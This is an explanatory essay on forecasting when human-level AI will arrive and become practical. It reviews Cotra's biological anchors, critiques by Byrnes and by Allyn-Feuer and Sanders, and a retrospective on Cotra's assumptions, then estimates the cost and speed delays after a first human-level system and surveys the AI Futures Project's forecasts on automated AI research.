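| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | $0.25 |
| Carlsmith, central estimate | 10<sup>15</sup> | $2.50 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10<sup>16</sup> | $25 |
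| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> | $250,000 to $2.5 million |

### Cotra's formula for training

The best-known forecast of this type adds the cost of training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For most of the cases it considers, the report estimates the computation as

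training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*<sup>α</sup>

- *F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to handle as much information as a person does in a second. For a language model reading text, that is three or four words. Cotra takes 10<sup>15</sup> for the brain and multiplies it by ten, because engineers' designs may be less efficient, to get 10<sup>16</sup>.
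- *P* is the number of parameters. Judging by the networks of 2020, Cotra expects a model with this *F* to have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>.
- *K* × *P*<sup>α</sup> is the number of data points needed for training. In one worked example, Cotra sets *K* at 1,700 and α at 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points.
- *H* is the effective horizon length. It is the number of subjective seconds a model has to run before the training process can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse.

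*H* multiplies the computation needed for training because the model has to run for that long to produce each data point. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback on each prediction immediately. If a model is learning to run a research project and is scored only after a year, each score takes a year of computation.

With the values above, training takes 1,700 × (3 × 10<sup>14</sup>)<sup>0.8</sup> data points, or about 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>. The table completes the calculation for the middle of Cotra's short and long horizon ranges.

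| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | 32 seconds | 1 year, or 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds |
| FLOP per data point (*F* × *H*) | 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Data points | 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Training FLOP | 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> |

The model is the same size in both columns, but training takes a million times as much computation in the second. At 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar, which Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, training even the short-horizon model would cost $2 quadrillion. Cotra used ranges of values instead of single ones, and gives medians of about 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP.

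The horizon length *H* was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. The argument for a long horizon is that transformative AI would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution probably produced that ability by selecting among animals over whole generations, so it may take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

Developers can also shorten the horizon in several ways. A supervisor can reward steps that usually lead to a good result, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth long before the benefit appears. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long ones. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives the example of a model that has learned to write a good next sentence and may be able to write a whole essay by repeating that step.

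A small change in the mix of lessons can greatly change the average horizon. Suppose a fraction *q* of the training data consists of one-second lessons, the same fraction of the remainder consists of ten-second lessons, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is then 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2.

### Six anchors and a date

Cotra estimates the computing needed to train a human-level system using six "biological anchors", each based on a different fact about living things, and gives each anchor a probability.

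| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | The formula, with *H* from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | The formula, with a parameter for each byte of the human genome and *H* of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
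| Medium horizon | The formula, with *H* from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | The formula, with *H* from about 9 hours to 32 years | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first nerve cells | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. For that anchor, Cotra assumes that 10<sup>21</sup> creatures were alive at any time and that each performed 10,000 FLOP per second, about as much as a tiny worm. Over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of evolution, this totals 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

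All these figures are for the methods of 2020. To find out when a developer could afford them, Cotra assumed that:

- better methods would halve the requirement every two to three years
- the price of computation would halve every two and a half years
- after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy.

Epoch AI summarises the result as an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set limits on the date.

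### Where would the experience come from?

Karnofsky notes that, besides paying for computation, developers have to give a model a huge number of tries at the key tasks, and that arranging this may be prohibitively difficult.

Cotra's formula gives a requirement of 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> data points. If people had to make the training tasks, and each task supplied a thousand data points and cost $200, the low end of what developers pay today, training would take 650 billion tasks. Those tasks would cost $130 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, and cheaper chips would not reduce that cost.

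Pretraining and automatic graders have eliminated much of this work, but not for jobs such as nursing. The objection still applies to those jobs, and Cotra's dates don't account for it.

### One lifetime of learning

Byrnes objects that Cotra gives too little weight to the lifetime anchor. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, uses 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Cotra estimated that this much computation cost about $10 million in 2019.

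Cotra gave the anchor only 5 percent, mainly because existing models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Also, if training were so cheap, some company would probably have built a human-level system already.

Byrnes replies that both reasons apply only to today's neural networks. If human intelligence depends on a fundamentally different way of learning that nobody has discovered yet, he argues, a system that used it should learn from about as little data as a person does, and no company could have trained one before the discovery. Byrnes also rejects Cotra's extra factor of 1,000 for the inefficiency of human engineering. Carlsmith's estimate is already in computer operations, so Byrnes thinks the factor counts the inefficiency twice. He expects an efficient version to need less computation than the brain estimate implies, just as a laptop can do arithmetic without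 simulating a calculator.

On these assumptions, Byrnes thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance that, once researchers understood the method, industrial-scale training systems would be less than ten years away and a training run would cost under $10 million. But he doesn't fully believe the assumptions, and his estimate doesn't cover when researchers would discover the method.

Experience with current methods supports Cotra's reasons. On Ord's assumptions about GPT-4, its pretraining took about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 60 human lifetimes by this measure, and it still fell well short of human-level skill. That isn't evidence against an undiscovered method, though, and Byrnes's argument is a reason to give some probability to a sudden fall in the computing needed for training, which forecasters cannot anticipate by extending past trends.

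### A chance of less than 1 percent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that transformative AI is very unlikely by 2043. They use a demanding standard, under which AI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than about $25 an hour. They list ten conditions, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply these probabilities.

| Condition | Probability |
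|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% |
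| Economic depressions do not prevent it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider a low enough running cost the least likely of their conditions to be met. A system that needs as much computation as they estimate the brain does would have cost up to $2.5 million an hour to run in 2023, and that cost would have to fall by a factor of 100,000. They expect chips to provide only 10 to 100 times as much computation per dollar, so most of the reduction would have to come from systems that need far less computation than a brain.

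They are very unsure how much computing such a system would need, so they give a 10 percent chance to each of ten levels, from 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second or less to 10<sup>25</sup> or more. They then combine these with their hardware forecast and add up the probabilities of the cases that cost less than $25 an hour, which gives 16 percent. This total leaves out several cases that cost exactly $25 an hour, and including them would raise it to about 26 percent.

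The assumed range of computing requirements matters more. If 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second is enough, their own hardware forecast makes the condition 98 percent likely, and the final result rises from 0.4 to 2.4 percent. The need for chips and electricity depends on the same uncertain requirement, because systems that need less computing also need fewer chips and less electricity. If the condition on chips and electricity also became nearly certain, the result would be about 5 percent, more than ten times the original.

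Today's models are evidence for the low end of the range. A model that uses 200 billion parameters per token and writes 100 tokens a second performs 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second. Even if a leading model needs ten times as much, it uses less than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain and about a millionth of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate. Such models already do many skilled tasks for a small fraction of what a person would charge. The tasks they still fail may need more computation, but it would be surprising if they needed a million times more.

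The learning condition also looks too pessimistic for office work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that people take decades to become chemists or lawyers, largely because they do one thing after another and learn from the results. A language model can learn much of both subjects within months, because thousands of chips process different texts at the same time. Their argument is stronger for physical skills, where a robot often has to wait to see the results of its actions.

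Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is estimated assuming the earlier conditions have been met. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say theirs are, and they raise some of them for this reason. However, it is hard to account fully for how one success affects the others. A discovery that made AI cheap to run might also make it quicker to train, and capable AI could help design robots and power stations. Any remaining underestimates compound over ten conditions. If each condition is 90 percent likely, the product is 35 percent, but if each is 80 percent likely, it is 11 percent.

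The probabilities of the last five conditions multiply to 38 percent, so the forecast could not exceed that figure however well the technology worked. A system that did nearly all intellectual work for a dollar an hour would also fail the test if good robots were still too expensive. The forecast is therefore weak evidence about when AI will reach human level in intellectual work.

### How Cotra's forecast fared

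In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander compared the report's assumptions with later events. He drew on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model. Davidson had modified the model to allow for AI speeding up its own development. This change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

Cotra and Davidson came close on both spending and the price of hardware, but they left out the growing length of training runs and badly underestimated how quickly methods would improve. The table shows the growth rates, with the first forecast calculated from the other two.

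| | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of training methods | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both combined | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Methods became about 200 percent more efficient each year, not 30 percent. When Crox put the actual growth rates into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

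A simplified calculation shows why the error mattered so much. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, about 100 billion times as much as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 by 2020. At constant growth of 3.6 times a year, developers would close the gap in 20 years, in 2040. At 10.7 times a year they would need 11 years. Correcting only the efficiency of methods gives 2032. (Cotra's own date was later than 2040 because the report expected growth to slow down.)

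Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. The estimate of its rate came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68 percent a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than progress on a narrow test. That adjustment accounts for about a third of the error. Most of the rest came from the choice of test. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers had already made most of the simple improvements.

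Other forecasters did not agree on a figure. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that people with strong forecasting records in a forecasting tournament gave answers that differed substantially from Cotra's on hardware costs, spending and algorithms.

The rate of algorithmic progress is still uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates for language models, all between roughly threefold and fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calculates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly later models matched an earlier result with less training computation, and it includes improvements made after pretraining. A forecast using MIRI's figures would give a much earlier date than one using a threefold rate.

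In his review, Alexander can check only the growth rates against what has happened, because nobody has yet trained a transformative system and the amount of computation it requires remains a guess. The revised date of 2030 depends on that guess as much as the original date did. Alexander argues that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and that using only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. That makes the forecast less sensitive to the choice of anchors, but it doesn't show that the middle anchor is right.

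The review also tries to test the horizons. It concludes that a horizon of seconds was too short, since models can now do tasks that take people hours. However, task length is different from Cotra's *H*, which measures how long training has to wait for a useful signal. Models learned many of the skills they use in these tasks by predicting one token at a time, so their success is some evidence that long tasks don't always need long horizons, and that Cotra's higher estimates were too high.

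Yudkowsky expected Cotra's dates to be too late, partly because he thought researchers would find an entirely new approach before then. No such approach has replaced large neural networks, but he appears to have been right that the dates were too late. Cotra had shifted the median earlier, to 2040, by 2022, and several forecasts from late 2026 give much earlier dates.

An estimate of computing cost is out of date within a few years unless it accounts for improving methods. Suppose a system would have taken 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP to train with the methods of 2020. At Cotra's rate of improvement, it would take about 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP in 2026. At the actual rate, it would take about 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, roughly 1/700 of the original figure. Any fall in chip prices would reduce the cost further.

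Methods would probably not keep improving at that rate if developers stopped buying more chips. A study described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest advances in methods had taken large amounts of computation to develop and test.

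## The delay between the first human-level system and a practical one

The first system that can do a skilled person's intellectual work may cost much more than employing the person. Buyers would then have to wait for the price to fall, and a short calculation gives the length of the wait.

### From a cost gap to a number of years

Let *R* be the cost ratio of the first human-level system, and suppose the price of the same capability falls by a factor of *f* each year. After *t* years the cost ratio is *R* ÷ *f*<sup>*t*</sup>. It reaches 1, the point where the system costs the same as a person, when

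years to parity = ln *R* ÷ ln *f*

| Starting cost ratio | Price falls threefold a year | Fivefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3.0 years |

A tenfold error in *R* shifts the date by only one to two years, so a rough guess at the first system's price is enough. The rate of decline is harder to estimate. The measured declines for benchmark scores were mostly between fivefold and twelvefold a year, but Epoch AI also gives a range of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. At 900-fold, a cost ratio of 100 would fall to 1 in eight months.

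There may be no delay. Leading models do the tasks they can complete for about 3 percent of the human price, and a human-level system with a similar ratio would be affordable from the start. A system that costs 100 times the human price is more likely if the developer reaches human level by having a model reason at enormous length or make many attempts at each task, as Ord expects.

Some buyers will also pay more than a person costs. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites OpenAI's figures on its own researchers. Among the heaviest tenth of AI users, coding-agent use rose from about $1,000 a day in early summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. An engineer at $120 an hour costs $960 for an eight-hour day. If a system costs 100 times as much as a person and its cost falls fivefold a year, a buyer willing to pay ten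 times the human price would wait 1.4 years instead of 2.9. AI companies may therefore start using a human-level system well before an accountancy firm does.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula depends on how fast the price of broad skill falls, but researchers have only measured the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which may fall faster. If the price of broad skill only halves each year, a 100-fold drop takes 6.6 years.

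The decline may also slow if general work requires some minimum model size. Suppose the price falls fivefold a year until the system costs ten times as much as a person, at which point the model can't shrink any further. After that, only cheaper chips lower the price, at an assumed 1.4-fold a year. The first stage takes 1.4 years and the second 6.8, so the system matches a person's cost after 8.2 years, instead of the 2.9 it would take if the fivefold decline continued.

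AI tools also make people more productive, which raises the standard the system has to meet. Suppose tools double an engineer's hourly output every year, while pay and the cost of the tools stay the same. A fivefold fall in the system's price each year then narrows the cost gap only 2.5-fold a year, and the system takes five years to match the engineer's cost for the same work.

AI could shorten the delay by speeding up the research that makes models cheaper. If research moved twice as fast, it would achieve in one year what used to take two, so a fivefold annual decline in cost would become 25-fold and the wait would fall from 2.9 years to 1.4. This assumes that the whole decline comes from research, but the part that comes from new chip factories would not speed up as easily.

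### A separate wait for speed

A system that responds too slowly has its own gap to close, at its own rate. If it takes *S* times as long as the job allows, and its response time falls by a factor of *g* a year, the wait is ln *S* ÷ ln *g*. The value of *g* depends on why the price is falling:

- If the model reaches the answer in fewer tokens, response time falls as fast as the price.
- If the model gets smaller, response time falls more slowly. By Erdil's square-root rule, a model a fifth as large is about 2.2 times as fast.
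- If electricity gets cheaper or competition squeezes profits, response time doesn't fall at all.

GPT-6 Astra would need to be about 64 times as fast to pass more than half of the real-time computer games in Aggarwal and Welleck's test. If prices fell fivefold each year, reaching that speed would take 2.6 years if the decline came entirely from using fewer tokens, and 5.2 years if it came entirely from smaller models. Faster hardware can close some of the gap immediately, but it costs more. At the same rate of decline, a price six times the standard one would take another 1.1 years to fall to the standard price.

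### How many copies the developer can run

Training a large model occupies a huge cluster of chips for months. The developer can then run the model on the same chips, so the first human-level system need not be a single machine.

Take a training run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that lasts 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or nearly four months. The cluster performs 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. To find out how many copies it can run, one needs the size of the model:

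1. Assume 20 training tokens per parameter and 1.5 FLOP per parameter for a forward pass, a little less than the usual figure of 2. Training on a token takes three times as much as a forward pass.
2. Add another half to the training computation, as a mild version of the horizon length in Cotra's model.
3. Training then takes 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 20 × *P*<sup>2</sup> FLOP, where *P* is the number of parameters. Setting this equal to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> gives a model of 471 billion parameters.
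4. One forward pass takes 1.5 × 471 billion, or about 707 billion FLOP.
5. Dividing the cluster's speed by this figure gives about 4.2 million tokens a second.

At 10 tokens a second each, that is 424,000 streams of text. Running day and night, they would run for as many hours a week as 1.8 million full-time employees work.

Using a hundred times as much computation to train a model in the same time would require a cluster a hundred times as fast. The model would also have ten times as many parameters, so the cluster could run only ten times as many streams.

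Real clusters would run fewer copies, because this calculation leaves out the time spent reading memory, which is longest for agents that keep a lot of earlier material in context. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, running a model like Kimi K2.6, could together generate 20 billion tokens a second for 8,000-token requests, but only 500 million for 128,000-token requests.

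The cluster could also replace far fewer people than the number of streams it can run. At $40 per million output tokens, the standard price of GPT-6.2 Astra, a stream of 10 tokens a second costs $1.44 an hour. A system that costs 100 times as much as a person paid $50 an hour costs $5,000 an hour, so it must use about 3,500 streams to do that person's work. The whole cluster could then do the work of only about 120 people at a time. A high cost ratio therefore limits the number of digital workers as well as delaying parity.

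The extra streams raise throughput but do not reduce latency, so each one still needs 200 seconds to write 2,000 tokens.

### Growth in running capacity

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure is based on an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips, as Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. A given amount of arithmetic speed can therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

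In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. They base this on projected shipments of the fast memory the chips need. Running nonstop, the more capable agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. However, no single developer will have all this hardware. A guest on the Dwarkesh Podcast estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together have about a third of the computing capacity coming online in 2026.

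Whether prices fall as fast as costs depends on how much work buyers find for the agents. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue would be about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Unless demand grows faster than that, the owners will have idle chips and a reason to cut prices.

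In May 2026, Epoch AI thought a shortage was more likely. The number of tokens that Google and other providers process had been growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. A shortage would let providers charge more for their best models and would push everyday users towards smaller ones. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models are. Prices could move either way for a few years, so *f* may differ widely from the rate at which the underlying costs fall.

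### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. It bases many of its dates on a simulation, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes. In outline:

1. Progress depends on effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The forecasters estimate how much of it a model needs to take over all of an AI company's coding, originally by extending METR's time horizons.
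2. Automated coding lets researchers set up experiments faster. The experiments still need chips, so additional coding help is worth less and less.
3. Models also improve in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. A model whose taste matches that of the best human researcher can do AI research without people. The forecasters call it a superhuman AI researcher.
4. A rough conversion then gives the date when AI matches top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

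Running cost and speed matter mainly through the definitions. A superhuman AI researcher is defined as having arrived when an AI company would rather rely on its AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. No company would choose an AI that was too slow or expensive for the job, so the arrival date already includes any delay in making the system practical, at least for a buyer with an AI company's budget. The definition for other work doesn't include price or response time.

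The simulation treats the training burden very simply, by assuming that data improve in step with methods. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, guessed that modeling the burden properly would lengthen the forecast a bit. This was one reason Lifland's own median was mid-2032, later than the simulation's late 2030. The simulation also leaves out AI's possible help in designing and making chips, which would shorten the forecast.

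By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had lost confidence in time horizons as a guide. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) points out that nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. They added two other measures, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers and the revenue of AI companies. Revenue best reflects practicality, since customers pay for what AI is worth to them after its errors and delays. In late 2025, the leading companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031, but no fast-growing industry has ever kept up such a rate for that long.

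The forecast dates moved much closer in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. The table shows when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive according to some of their methods.

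| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in models' research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI researchers report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulation runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The group now considers a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Its members give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

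The earliest date in the table, February, needs the most caution. Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive version of the simulation gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large, so the date comes from runs the forecasters had thought unusual. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later. The other methods do not depend on those runs, but most extend trends that are only months old.

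The group's record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Their forecast dates have also moved both later and earlier. The December 2025 simulation put automated coding three to five years later than its predecessor had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

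### What happens outside AI research

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report is evidence only about AI research. People who expect a long wait usually argue that AI will lack data from other fields, and evidence of faster AI research doesn't refute that argument. An AI could become the best machine-learning researcher in the world without anyone having recorded how a good nurse decides which patient to see next. Tadepalli finds this data bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the matter, and also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration.

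Patel used to share more of this caution. In early 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Much of this change came from AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

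The argument depends on the training burden. AI research, like mathematics, produces results that a computer can check. Patel thinks AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want new concepts while AI companies mostly want methods that work. Running cost is hardly an obstacle in this account. Patel sees signs that agents speed up research in OpenAI's rising use of them and in Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

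For other jobs, Patel relies on automated researchers to find better ways of learning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. On this view, training a model for office work remains a heavy burden until AI removes it.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI will remove this delay so soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an explosion in AI research would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Such an explosion would require better AI to get far more progress from a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, and to keep doing so through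 many rounds of improvement. Erdil considers the evidence for this too weak.

Kokotajlo, who puts the chance above 50 percent, expects the limitations of current systems, including their need for so much data, to disappear once AI does the research. No measurement yet shows which view is right. AI has clearly made some research faster, but nobody has shown that it can replace data that only years of practice in hospitals or factories would provide. Neither date is accompanied by an explicit calculation of what the finished system would cost to run.

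### Desk work, conversation and physical work

The same system can become practical at different times for different jobs. In an invented example, the first human-level system costs 100 times as much as a person and takes ten seconds to respond. The model then gets smaller, which each year cuts its price to a fifth and makes it 2.2 times as fast.

| Work | Time allowed | Wait for price | Wait for speed | Practical after |
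|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight report | 14 hours | 2.9 years | None | 2.9 years |
| Telephone conversation | 0.5 seconds | 2.9 years | 3.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Braking or catching a falling object | 0.1 seconds | 2.9 years | 5.7 years | At least 5.7 years |

Desk work has the shortest delay because most of it can be done in the background. It also has the most training data, although law and management have far fewer automatic graders than programming.

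In conversation, the difficulty is starting to reply quickly enough. People usually reply after about a fifth of a second. Speaking at a normal pace takes only about three or four tokens a second, which even a slow model can manage. But a model that generates 80 tokens a second can produce only 40 tokens of reasoning in a half-second pause. A system can gain time by thinking while the other person talks, or by saying that it needs a moment. Recordings of speech to train on are plentiful, but judging whether a conversation went well is harder.

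Physical work also requires a robot, whose cost does not fall with the price of tokens. If a robot costs $30 an hour to own and maintain and a worker costs $20, the robot would not be competitive even if the model were free. Collecting training data can also take longer than token prices take to fall. If a trade required 10 million hours of demonstrations and 1,000 operators each recorded 2,000 hours a year, collecting them would take five years. More operators, or useful video, would shorten this.

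With a fast controller, a robot can act without waiting for the general model, so some physical jobs will be practical much earlier than the table suggests. Erdil expects robots to do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. Laundry is an easy test of speed, because a shirt stays still while the robot decides what to do. Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, by then. That would be stronger evidence about speed if the games kept running while the model thought, since GPT-6 Astra passed only 9 percent of Aggarwal and Welleck's games under those conditions.

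A single date for human-level AI hides these differences, and small changes in the question can move the date by decades. In a 2023 survey cited in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the median answer of AI academics was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is for when AI might take over research at a company with enormous computing resources, while Erdil's date of 2040 is for full automation, so both could be right. However, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree directly about the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029.
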